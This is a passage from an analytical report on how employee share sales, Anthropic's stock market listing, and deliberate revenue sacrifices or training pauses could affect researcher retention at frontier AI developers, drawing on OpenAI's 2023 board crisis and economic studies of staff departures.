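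Owners keep any shares they don't sell and wait for another sale or a stock market listing. The company doesn't have to hold another sale, and a planned one can collapse, as OpenAI's staff feared theirs would in 2023.

### Who pays for the shares

When investors buy shares from staff, the company's cash and number of shares stay the same. Investors including SoftBank and Thrive Capital bought the shares in OpenAI's earlier sales. In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The purchase covered about 0.8% of the company and cost an amount equal to more than half of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

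If a company pays a fair price and cancels the shares it buys, the remaining shares keep their value. For example, a company worth $100 billion might have 1 billion shares, each worth $100. If it buys 100 million of them for $10 billion, it is left with $90 billion and 900 million shares, still worth $100 each. If it pays $125 a share instead, it spends $12.5 billion, and the remaining shares are worth about $97. The sellers gain $2.5 billion at the other owners' expense.

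A developer could deliberately overpay for staff's shares in this way to compensate them for its decision to give up revenue, but colleagues who kept their shares would bear part of the cost. It could not lawfully have staff sell to outside investors at the old price while hiding that decision.

### The sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

| Sale | Buyer | Amount | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
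| OpenAI, December 2024 | SoftBank | up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic | not given | $58 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | investors | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | investors | less than $6 billion | $350 billion |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | about $7 billion | $852 billion |

OpenAI held at least eight share sales in five years, and its employees had received more than $9 billion from them by June 2026, according to HR Reporter. Most of that came from the October 2025 sale. More than 600 current and former employees took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 people received about $2.25 billion, or a third of that sale's proceeds, and the others averaged a little over $8 million. The sale was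 one of the first since OpenAI launched ChatGPT, according to American Bazaar. Many employees were selling for the first time because they had to hold their shares for two years before selling.

OpenAI had tripled the limit from $10 million. The Decoder reports that investors asked for this, while Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* reports that the old limit had frustrated top research staff. Both may be true, since investors wanted more shares and senior researchers had more to sell. If the researchers' frustration influenced the decision, OpenAI presumably thought letting them sell more would help keep them.

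In March 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before counting the money they were putting in, 46% more than in October. If the company issued no other new shares in between, someone who sold $30 million of stock in October could have had about $44 million by keeping it.

### How selling affects the decision to stay

Employees value shares more if they can sell them. Someone who cannot sell might move to a listed company just to be paid in stock they can sell. HR Reporter quotes Javier Avalos, who runs a data firm covering private shares. He says that when employees have been fully vested for a while, "you start to feel a lot of pressure to provide liquidity". His firm benefits when such shares trade, but the frustration at OpenAI fits his account.

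Selling shares removes one reason to leave, the need for cash, but it also makes leaving easier. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in vested shares, $2 million in unvested shares and $200,000 in savings, and would like to spend two years on an idea of their own. They can't easily afford to without a sale, but they could if they sold $3 million of vested shares. They would still forfeit the $2 million in unvested shares if they resigned, because tender offers cover only vested stock.

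Whether people stay or leave therefore depends on what they want the money for. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees told The New York Times they planned to buy and furnish family homes and support relatives, and that some were considering donations worth millions. None of these plans requires them to resign, although someone who owns a house outright can more easily accept a lower salary elsewhere.

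SignalFire's retention data suggest that a lab can keep its staff without tender offers. Anthropic kept more of its early recruits for two years than OpenAI did, although OpenAI had already held several tender offers and Anthropic held its first only in May 2025, after the period the data cover. Other differences between the labs could easily explain the gap, and OpenAI might have kept even fewer people without its tender offers.

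### Staff who refuse to sell

In spring 2026, investors wanted to buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic shares, but employees put less than that up for sale, according to *OpenAI's at $852B. Employees still won't sell* (Smalera, 2026). The article comes from a company that deals in private shares. It cites the research firm PitchBook, which found that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were increasingly turning down offers for their shares, even at prices above their employer's own valuation.

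The most likely explanation is that they expected the shares to keep rising. OpenAI's valuation had risen more than fivefold since the December 2024 sale, so employees could see how much early sellers had missed. Anthropic's staff were right to wait, because the company was worth more than three times as much by November. But some employees may have wanted to defer a tax bill or save their shares for charity. Eligibility rules and limits per person could also have reduced the number of shares offered for sale.

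SpaceX employees who kept their shares also gained by waiting, though by August the gain was smaller than it had been at the listing price. They could have sold at $421 a share in December 2025, or $84.20 after adjusting for a later five-for-one split. SpaceX listed at $135 in June, and by early August its shares traded at $108 to $115. That was 15% to 20% below the listing price but still at least 28% above the December price.

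Pau reports in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, fell sharply in the six months after its listing. Employees who had held on to their shares lost money.

Staff who keep their shares would lose more than those who sell some if their employer gave up revenue. Suppose two Anthropic researchers each had $5 million in vested shares in February 2026. One kept everything, while the other sold $2 million worth and put the money in the bank. After the price tripled, they held shares worth $15 million and $9 million. If the company then gave up revenue and the price fell by a third as a result, the first would lose $5 million and the second $3 million.

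### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its stock market listing at $83 a share on 18 November 2026. Eight days earlier it had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but demand was strong and it offered 980 million. Anthropic sold 956 million of these and existing shareholders sold the other 23.6 million, according to Anthropic (2026). The existing shareholders' shares sold for just under $2 billion, which matches the amount that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) says the co-founders received. If the co-founders shared it equally, each got about $280 million, or 1.4% of a stake worth nearly $20 billion.

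At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion on the broader share count mentioned earlier. Its employees' stakes were worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026). A tender offer on the scale of OpenAI's could have turned only a small part of that wealth into cash.

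The average is misleading because early employees own much more than recent ones. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, Cameron (2026) cites an estimate that 600 early employees have more than $100 million each and that up to 2,800 people have more than $10 million. Cameron also reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. Even if the share price fell by half, from $83 to $41.50, the average option would still make a profit of $38.59. Early employees would therefore still be rich after almost any plausible loss, whereas someone who joined just before the listing might have no gain left.

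Lock-up rules limited how much staff could sell at first. On the first day, staff and other insiders could sell 315 million shares, a tenth of their combined holdings. Those shares were worth some $31 billion at that day's closing price, more than four times OpenAI's August purchase. Nobody has published how many they sold. Fore reports that staff can sell another 35% after Anthropic announces its 2026 results, so more than half of their shares will stay locked up for longer.

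According to MarketWatch, other large blocks totalling about 1.3 billion shares are due for release sooner, on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. If many of their owners sell, the price could fall before staff can sell most of their own shares.

The share price has already moved a great deal. The table shows what 20,000 shares, the number that vest in one year in the earlier examples, would have been worth at different times.

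| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of 20,000 shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 | $1.66 million |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.23 million |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.94 million |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $1.77 million |
| 3 December, highest price of the day | $123.18 | $2.46 million |

The shares slid in the first few days while the wider market rose, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (2026). They then gained 34% in a week, Moadel reports in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026). The December price was a record, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

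### Departures around the listing

On the day trading began, Palazzolo asked whether the new wealth would make people leave, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Two weeks later there was little sign of an exodus. The clearest departure was Tom Blomfield's. He had joined in July in a compute role, according to Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026). On an ordinary vesting schedule, he would have owned little or none of his grant by the time he left, so the listing is unlikely to have made him rich enough to leave.

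More of the publicly reported departures came before the listing. Three people left the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, within two weeks, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, a Chinese article from early November. One of them, product lead Cat Wu, went to OpenAI.

Another member of the Claude Code team, Thariq Shihipar, announced his departure on 24 October. He praised Anthropic's mission and called the job his most enjoyable, though sometimes his most stressful, according to EconoTimes' *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year* (2026). He planned to take a break. A month later, Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) repeated an unconfirmed report that he was joining OpenAI.

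These people had little financial reason to wait for the listing. The rules for first-day sales covered both former and current employees, so someone with vested shares could leave in October and still sell in November. But leaving meant giving up unvested shares, which most people expected to become easy to sell within weeks.

It is too soon to tell whether the listing will cause more departures. Most staff could sell only a tenth of their shares, and some who plan to leave may be waiting for a vesting date or year-end bonus. The months after the next big release of staff shares, in early 2027, will be a better test. Even then, a rise in departures could have other causes, such as a better model from a rival.

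### What happened to inventors at earlier listings

Evidence from other industries suggests that a listing can drive researchers away. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Shai Bernstein (2015) studied American companies that applied to list between 1985 and 2003, comparing those that listed with those that withdrew and stayed private.

Comparing companies that listed with those that withdrew would be misleading, because companies with poor prospects may be more likely to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each company applied to list. Suppose two similar companies apply at different times, and one lists after the market rises while the other withdraws after it falls. The fall has little to do with the quality of the second company's research, so if many such companies later differ in their research, the listing is the likely cause.

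The companies that listed produced about as many patents as before, but the quality of their inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% compared with companies that stayed private. Skilled inventors left, and those who remained did less influential work. The listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying outside technology.

The inventors may have left because they could finally sell their shares, or because shareholders wanted safer projects. Bernstein found some evidence of shareholder pressure. The effects were weaker at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from investors.

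Anthropic's managers are better protected from shareholder pressure than most. The company's co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If shareholder pressure caused most of the damage in Bernstein's study, Anthropic should suffer less of that damage.

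A listing could also change less for staff at AI labs than it did for the inventors in the study. Inventors at the companies that withdrew their listings probably had few ways to sell their shares, whereas OpenAI staff have had regular tender offers. On the other hand, the sums at Anthropic are so large that many employees could retire, which probably few of the inventors could do. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at a frontier developer, which may keep its most valuable discoveries secret. Bernstein's study is a good reason to expect some departures after a listing, but his 40% figure should not be applied to an AI lab.

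### Finding buyers after a sacrifice

Staff at a listed developer could still sell their shares after it gave up revenue, because there is nearly always a buyer at some price on a stock exchange. A private developer would have to persuade investors to buy shares in another tender offer, which it could probably do if it gave up only a modest amount of revenue. *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman thinks demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, though he has an interest in encouraging that demand. OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

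A developer's decision to give up revenue could quickly turn a shortage of people selling its shares into a shortage of buyers. Suppose investors want $6 billion of the shares, and staff offer only $4 billion because they expect the price to rise. After the developer announces its decision, investors want only $3 billion, at a lower price, and staff offer $8 billion because they no longer expect much growth. Each person can then sell less than 40% of what they offer. Employees who refused to sell earlier because they were optimistic would be among the most disappointed.

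If the developer gave up profit permanently, investors would have little reason to buy its shares. Whoever guaranteed its compute could buy them instead. Buying $2 million of shares a year from each of 500 researchers would cost $1 billion a year, much less than a frontier developer's compute. But the guarantor would have to set the price without a market to guide it. If it promised a fixed amount, the shares would in effect become a cash bonus, with no chance of the large gains that attract optimistic recruits.

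### A share price that changes every day

A private company's staff may not learn for months how a decision affected the value of their shares. OpenAI's August purchase used roughly the same valuation as its March funding round, although investors' opinion of the company could have changed several times in between. Anthropic's staff can look up the value of their shares at any moment. If the price fell by 20% the morning the company announced a sacrifice, every employee and every recruiter at a rival lab would know roughly what the decision had cost the staff.

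A small sacrifice would be much harder to detect. In the earlier example, giving up a fifth of one year's profit lowered a company's valuation by less than 2%. That would be hard to pick out among price changes as large as the 9% fall in Anthropic's shares on their second day of trading. Giving up a fifth of profit every year lowered the valuation by 20%, which would be easy to notice.

The fall might be larger than the lost profit alone would justify, because investors have paid for growth. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors were already worried about slowing revenue growth when the shares began trading. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford, told Newsweek that Anthropic now has to grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

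A public share price can also reassure staff. If investors think that holding back a dangerous model will protect the company from lawsuits or regulation, the shares may hardly fall, and staff will see that at once. In a private company, they would have to guess how the decision had affected the value of their shares, and some might assume it had fallen sharply.

Anthropic's shareholders have so little voting power that they would find it hard to stop the company from sacrificing commercial success for its public purpose. Its legal form also requires it to balance their financial interests against that purpose. But shareholders can sell, and the resulting fall in the share price would reduce the wealth of the researchers the company needs. Shareholders could therefore influence the decision through the staff.

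A developer could weaken that influence by waiting until its staff had sold more of their shares. An Anthropic employee who sold a tenth of their shares on the first day still has nine tenths exposed to a fall in the price. If they have sold three quarters by 2028, only a quarter will be exposed. They would then have less reason to oppose a sacrifice, but they would also have enough cash to leave for any other reason.

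## What happens to staff when a company gives up revenue or its prospects worsen?

No frontier developer seems to have deliberately given up a large part of its revenue, so there is no direct evidence of how its researchers would react. The closest evidence comes from ordinary companies that lost business against their will and from a few smaller acts of restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Companies heading for bankruptcy

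Employment at a company falls by an average of 27% in the two years around a default on its bonds, and by half or more around a bankruptcy, so people have good reason to avoid employers in trouble. In *Boarding a Sinking Ship?*, Jennifer Brown and David Matsa tested whether they do, using data from a large online job platform. Job seekers had a fairly accurate idea of companies' financial health, and weaker companies attracted fewer and less qualified applicants, according to NBER's *Job Applications to Distressed Firms* (2012). Worse vacancies are unlikely to explain this, because the result held when Brown and Matsa compared applications for the same job, and advertised salaries if anything went up.

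Applications to the struggling companies fell most among people who would have had to move from another state or who had less unemployment insurance. Frontier researchers have little to fear from unemployment, because a rival would probably hire them quickly. But the companies found it especially hard to fill jobs that required a lot of education.

Baghai, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Talent in Distressed Firms*, examined which employees leave first as a company approaches bankruptcy. They matched 2,448 Swedish companies that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011 with similar companies that did not. They compared departures in the three years before bankruptcy with departures in the two years before that. Sweden used to test all young men for military service, so the researchers knew how the men at each company had scored on reasoning and on traits such as persistence. They defined top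 talent as the top 5% of scorers within a company.

About 19% of the workers in the sample left their employer in a typical year. As bankruptcy approached, that rate rose by 6.2 percentage points for most workers and 10.4 points for top talent, relative to the matched companies. The failing companies did not hire more high scorers to make up for the loss. Most of these departures were probably voluntary, because Swedish law requires all but the smallest companies to lay off their newest employees first, and the highest scorers tended to leave before more recently hired colleagues. But the average company had only 33 employees, so top talent often meant one or two people at each company.

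### Lost sales without a risk of bankruptcy

A developer with guaranteed compute could give up sales and remain solvent. Baghai and colleagues also tested a similar situation, using sharp rises in the Swedish krona that reduced the value of companies' exports. Among exporters with above-average debt, the chance of bankruptcy within about three years rose by 0.7 percentage points from a typical 1.4%, and top talent became 1.4 percentage points more likely to leave than their colleagues. Neither figure changed noticeably at exporters with less debt.

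The most able employees therefore seem to have left because their employer might fail, not simply because its sales had dropped. However, the test compares them with colleagues at the same company, so it could miss a rise in departures that was equally large among all employees. Most of these workers also probably owned few shares in their employer, whereas a researcher with $2 million in unvested stock can lose a great deal when the price falls, even if the company is in no danger of failing.

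Jeff Gortmaker, Jessica Jeffers and Michael Junho Lee found a similar difference between kinds of bad news when they studied LinkedIn activity. Employees made more professional contacts after a rating agency warned that it might downgrade their company's debt, and skilled and senior staff reacted most. Missed earnings targets produced no significant reaction, according to Chicago Booth Review's *A Credit Warning Can Spook Employees* (2020). However, many of the employees who made new contacts stayed at their companies.

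Better evidence on share prices comes from companies whose employees held "underwater" options, which let them buy shares for more than the current price. Mary Ellen Carter and Luann Lynch compared companies that lowered the purchase price of such options in 1998 with companies that did not. Knowledge at Wharton reports that overall staff turnover in 1999 was significantly lower at the companies that lowered the price, though executive turnover was no different. This fits the finding by Aldatmaz and colleagues that options reduced departures only when the market had risen. Companies that lowered the price may also have done other things to keep their staff, so the change to the options may not explain the whole difference.

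A developer that gives up revenue could likewise lower the purchase price of its employees' options. Suppose a researcher has options to buy 20,000 shares at $100 each, and the share price falls to $66.67. If the company lowers the purchase price to $66.67 and the shares later recover to $100, the researcher gains about $670,000 instead of nothing. Most of Anthropic's options already have a purchase price low enough that they would not need this change.

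Giving up revenue by choice differs from financial distress in other ways. A solvent company can choose when to act, explain its reasons and promise retention payments that staff will believe, whereas employees of a failing company may doubt that it will survive to pay them. But a failing company is still trying to recover its sales. If a developer has given up sales permanently, its staff cannot expect the share price to recover in the same way.

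The reason for a loss may also affect whether staff leave. *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026) reports Cornell research showing that employees become more likely to quit after their company commits fraud, damages the environment or otherwise violates public trust. The pattern held across levels of seniority, education and income. A developer that holds back a dangerous model loses sales but may avoid a scandal that would have led staff to quit.

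### When departures cause more departures

In 2021 the bank Credit Suisse lost heavily when two of its clients, Archegos and Greensill Capital, collapsed. Bankers who had nothing to do with either client began to leave, partly because "nobody wanted to be the last man standing". *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) uses the case to introduce a mathematical model of how departures spread. When people who are hard to replace leave, the company becomes less likely to succeed, so its shares and bonuses are worth less to those who remain. More people then leave, even if everyone would have been better off staying.

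According to Quartz (2026), Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 7% on the first trading day after John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic in June 2026, days after Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI. The fall reduced the value of their former colleagues' stock. Hoffmann and Vladimirov cite an industry study of more than 10 million workers, in which one resignation from a team was associated with a 9% higher probability of another. The association was two to three times as strong in smaller teams. Some of these resignations may have had a common cause, such as a bad manager.

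Unvested equity can slow such a run. In Hoffmann and Vladimirov's example, a company has 100 shares and promises 50 new ones to each of two workers if they stay. Each owns 25% of the company if both stay, but if one leaves and forfeits the shares, the other owns a third. The remaining worker therefore loses money only if the departure lowers the company's value by more than a quarter.

This protection is weak at a large developer. Suppose 500 researchers hold unvested shares that make up 2% of the company, and 100 of them resign. If the company cancels the forfeited shares, everyone else's stake grows by only about 0.4%. If it instead divides them among the 400 researchers who stayed, each has 25% more unvested equity, enough to offset a 20% fall in the share price. A developer planning to give up revenue could announce beforehand that it will divide forfeited shares this way.

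A company could also guarantee some people's pay. Suppose two workers each want $100,000 and the company can be sure of having only $100,000. If it ties part of both workers' pay to results, each has to worry that the other will leave and hurt those results. If it guarantees one of them the full $100,000 in cash, that person will stay whatever happens, and the other can rely on that. A developer might therefore give fixed cash guarantees to the researchers whose departure would most alarm their colleagues.

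### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a board member, had supported the dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year.

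The board's decision threatened the staff's wealth, though the board was not trying to give up revenue. Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which was expected to close in early December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected either no sale or a lower price. A week earlier, other private holders had been offering shares at a valuation above $100 billion. That market dried up on the Friday, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

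On Saturday night the sale seemed safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. But on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Just before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab.

The next day some 500 employees signed a letter saying they "may choose to resign" unless the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman, according to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. The letter said that Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. By that evening more than 700 of the 770 employees had signed, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them. Sutskever apologised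 and signed the letter too.

Investors added to the pressure. Some considered suing, and some considered valuing their OpenAI shares at zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money. The directors were at first prepared to find out whether staff would quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They never found out, because Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

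### Why nearly everyone signed

Employees had a strong financial reason to sign the open letter. Fortune (2023) judged the share sale "as good as dead" without Altman, and pointed out that staff would also lose out by moving to Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarises Business Insider's reporting, says employees were reluctant to move because they considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic and worried about losing money.

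Signing the letter could make financial sense even for an employee who did not want to leave. Suppose their shares would be worth $2 million if Altman came back, $500,000 if the company carried on without him, and nothing if most of the staff resigned. If the letter would lead to either Altman's return or mass resignation, signing is worthwhile as long as the chance of his return is above 25%. The actual risk was smaller, because the letter said only that people "may" resign. The 700 signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many would have left.

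The resignations on the Friday are better evidence of loyalty, because Brockman and the three researchers left before Microsoft had offered them anything and while the share sale was still pending. But Brockman had just lost his seat on the board, and all four could expect good offers elsewhere.

Many employees also distrusted the directors. Altman's dismissal had surprised the staff, and they wrote in their letter that the board had "undermined our mission and company". Even Shear, whom the board had chosen, said the way it removed Altman "has seriously damaged our trust", according to PYMNTS, and he planned to investigate. This distrust explains why the staff wanted the directors both to reinstate Altman and to resign.

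Peer pressure probably mattered most to the people who signed last. Once 500 colleagues had signed, anyone who refused risked being one of a few dozen who hadn't. Staff also pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. But signatures would have increased during the day even without such pressure, as more people read the letter.

Sutskever's behaviour is hard to explain by money alone. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. If he owned the same fraction in 2023, his shares were worth about $700 million at the price of the planned sale. Yet he helped remove Altman while that sale was pending. He had also turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI. He later said he had not wanted OpenAI to be destroyed, which would explain why he changed sides once nearly everyone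 was threatening to leave.

Money, loyalty and distrust all gave staff a reason to sign, so we can't tell how many would have signed for any one of them alone. But the episode shows how quickly employees can organise against a board when a rich company offers to hire them all. A board that imposed a large loss of revenue on a popular chief executive could face the same threat. A chief executive who chose to give up the revenue and explained the decision to staff would be in a much stronger position, because loyalty and trust would then give staff reasons to support it.

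### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove some of the limits on how its models could be used. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (Freedman, *Anthropic files for IPO*). Such a label can discourage the government and defence contractors from buying a company's products.

The refusal did not stop Anthropic from recruiting prominent researchers. Jumper joined in June, after the designation. Zeki's figures on moves to Anthropic are less useful here, because some or all of the period they cover came before the dispute.

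Anthropic's staff did not have to accept a fall in their wealth, either. The company's valuation rose from about $350 billion in February to nearly $1 trillion by June, overtaking OpenAI's. Its revenue grew by about $5 billion between the second and third quarters. Even if the dispute had cost it $500 million in sales per quarter, that would have been about 3% of its third-quarter revenue and a tenth of the increase. The case involved a small sacrifice by a fast-growing company, and a lasting loss of revenue could have very different effects.

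Agreeing to the Pentagon's terms might have driven away more people than refusing did. Researchers later made it harder for Anthropic to settle the dispute, so some evidently cared about the terms. If, for example, refusing led 1% of researchers to leave over the lost sales and agreeing led 3% to leave in protest, the company would keep more of its staff by refusing. Nobody has published the real figures, but they could easily differ between developers, since researchers who dislike military work may avoid companies that do it.

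### Withheld models and paused training

Anthropic also chose not to release its Mythos model widely. According to Freedman, it used the model with partners to find and fix security weaknesses in software. Its researchers could still work with the model, and the company's valuation kept rising. There were no reports of a wave of departures over the decision. Outsiders cannot tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up, since it could sell other models to the same customers.

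OpenAI's pauses affected researchers' work more directly. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On the frontier view, pauses are more worrying because they could put the lab behind its rivals.

But the pauses were short. Even if all training had stopped both times, OpenAI would have lost about 25 days. In the earlier example, a developer that moved a fifth of its research effort elsewhere fell two and a half months behind in a year. OpenAI's revenue and valuation also kept growing quickly, so staff saw no obvious financial loss.

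Cat Wu moved from Anthropic to OpenAI around the start of November, which shows that OpenAI could still recruit from its closest rival. But one product leader's move is weak evidence about researchers, and someone who joined after the second pause had no reason to expect it to last. An open-ended pause would be a much harder test of OpenAI's ability to recruit, particularly if rivals continued training.

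### Resistance from staff who own shares

Employees who dislike a sacrifice can oppose it without resigning, by arguing against it in meetings, organising a letter or warning managers that others will leave. Someone with a large vested stake has more reason to do this than to quit. The researcher in the earlier example who kept all their Anthropic shares, and stood to lose $5 million, could not avoid the loss by resigning, but even a 10% chance of persuading managers to drop the plan would be worth $500,000 to them.

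The executives who make the decision may own far more equity than their staff. WIRED reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds about $30 billion of the company's shares. If OpenAI gave up a fifth of its profit every year and its valuation fell by 20%, Brockman would lose about $6 billion. That money may matter less to someone who could never spend it, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give most of their wealth away. Still, executives who support giving up profit must act against their own financial interests and ask their staff to do the same.

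Outsiders rarely see this kind of resistance. If managers abandon a plan because staff object, nobody resigns and the company has nothing to announce. The acts of restraint that become public are mostly ones staff were willing to accept. The lack of a mass departure after Anthropic's refusal is therefore weak evidence about how employees would respond to a much larger sacrifice.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff overruled the board without owning a majority of the company's votes. They had leverage because the company could not operate without them. A guaranteed supply of compute would not reduce that leverage and might increase it, because a developer with all the chips it needs still has to find people who can use them.

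### Staff who want more caution

Some researchers use the same leverage in the opposite direction, as they did in the campaigns of 2026. Curi writes that any deal a leading company makes with the government or its rivals will also have to satisfy its top scientists. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

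Curi reports that the most sought-after researchers have favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to criticise their employers' strategy in public. A researcher whose shares vest quickly forfeits less by resigning, so a threat to leave over safety is more believable. The same terms would also make it easier to leave if the company made a sacrifice that reduced its share price.

The cautious staff may be a smaller group. About 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter to bring back Altman, while roughly a tenth signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the first letter concerned an emergency at their own company and the second a proposal to the US government. OpenAI had also grown more than fivefold between the two. Many employees probably feel conflicted, since they own valuable shares and also worry about what their company is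 building.

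## How much does a developer depend on its present researchers?

OpenAI's board gave way to its staff in 2023 because it could not have replaced 700 people. Most losses are far smaller, and a developer can survive many of them. The harm from losing a researcher depends on how long the developer takes to replace what that person contributed and how much a rival gains.

### What leaves with a researcher

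Skill is usually the easiest thing to replace, because other people have it too. A developer that loses an expert in large training runs can hire one from another lab. But perhaps fewer than 1,000 people can advance the frontier on their own, so hiring a replacement may take months and require a large offer.

Researchers also know things that their employer never published, such as which mixtures of data work, which settings make a large training run collapse and which promising ideas failed. When a researcher leaves, the developer loses exclusive use of what they know. It loses the knowledge itself only if no remaining colleague has it and nobody wrote it down, in which case it has to repeat the experiments.

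Trade-secret law limits what recruits may pass on, but they still know which ideas failed at their old employer. Apple is suing OpenAI over confidential information, and Axios reports that OpenAI employs more than 400 former Apple staff.

The research group Epoch AI argues that rivals cannot catch up just by learning a leader's methods. Even a company that immediately knew how to copy them would need perhaps three months for a new training run, plus time to find out what works in practice. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A recruit who already knows which experiments fail could save them some of that compute, though it is hard to tell how much. In theory, companies that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, but Epoch AI found this pattern only in MiniMax's spending, not in Zhipu's.

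The third loss is the working team. Axios notes that research depends on trust, institutional knowledge and groups that stay together for a long time. Colleagues learn whose results to rely on and who can fix a failing run. A rival that hires several of them at once also gains some of that trust and shared knowledge, as Meta did when it hired the three founders of OpenAI's Zurich office.

### Ten departures from one team

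Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers in 100 teams of ten, and three people on each team know each of its unwritten techniques. If each team loses one person, the lab loses 100 researchers but no techniques, and nine colleagues remain to train each replacement. If all ten members of one team leave, the lab loses everything that only they knew.

Losing a whole team of ten can also waste more time than losing 100 researchers scattered across the lab. If each of the 100 scattered replacements needs six months to become useful, the lab loses 50 years of work. The ten people who replace a whole team have nobody to teach them, so they might need 18 months each, or 15 years in total. But suppose the team was training a model that 400 other researchers depend on, and its departure delays the model by six months. If the delay wastes half of those researchers' time, the lab loses another 100 years of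 work, which brings the total to 115 years, more than twice the loss from the 100 scattered departures.

A delayed training run may also leave expensive chips idle. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. If a delay left a tenth of that capacity unused for a month, the company would waste about $330 million, roughly 250 times what an average employee costs it in a year. In practice, it would find other work for most of the chips. A guarantor could cover the financial loss, but the run would still be a month late.

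A developer that expects researchers to leave can prepare by having people write down their methods and making sure someone outside each team understands that team's work. It might also concentrate its retention payments on the few teams that everyone else depends on.

Labs have recovered from serious losses of researchers. OpenAI lost researchers to Meta but still had one of the best models in late 2026, GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek finished its V4 model although ten core researchers had left. But OpenAI could attract replacements with shares that were rising quickly. A developer whose shares had just fallen would probably need longer to replace similar losses.

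### Staff and compute as shares of cost

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra went to people. For most of these models, they assumed a typical contributor had spent a fifth of a full-time job on the work. They put median pay, including equity, at $330,000 a year. To allow for experiments and failed attempts, they multiplied the compute for the final training run by between 1.2 and 4. For hardware, they counted only the value the chips lost during the work, not their full purchase price.

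"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing the models it studied, and computing hardware for 47% to 64%. Excluding equity, the staff share fell to between 19% and 33%. The assumed pay now looks very low, since OpenAI's average stock compensation in 2025 was more than four times as much, but spending on compute has also grown enormously.

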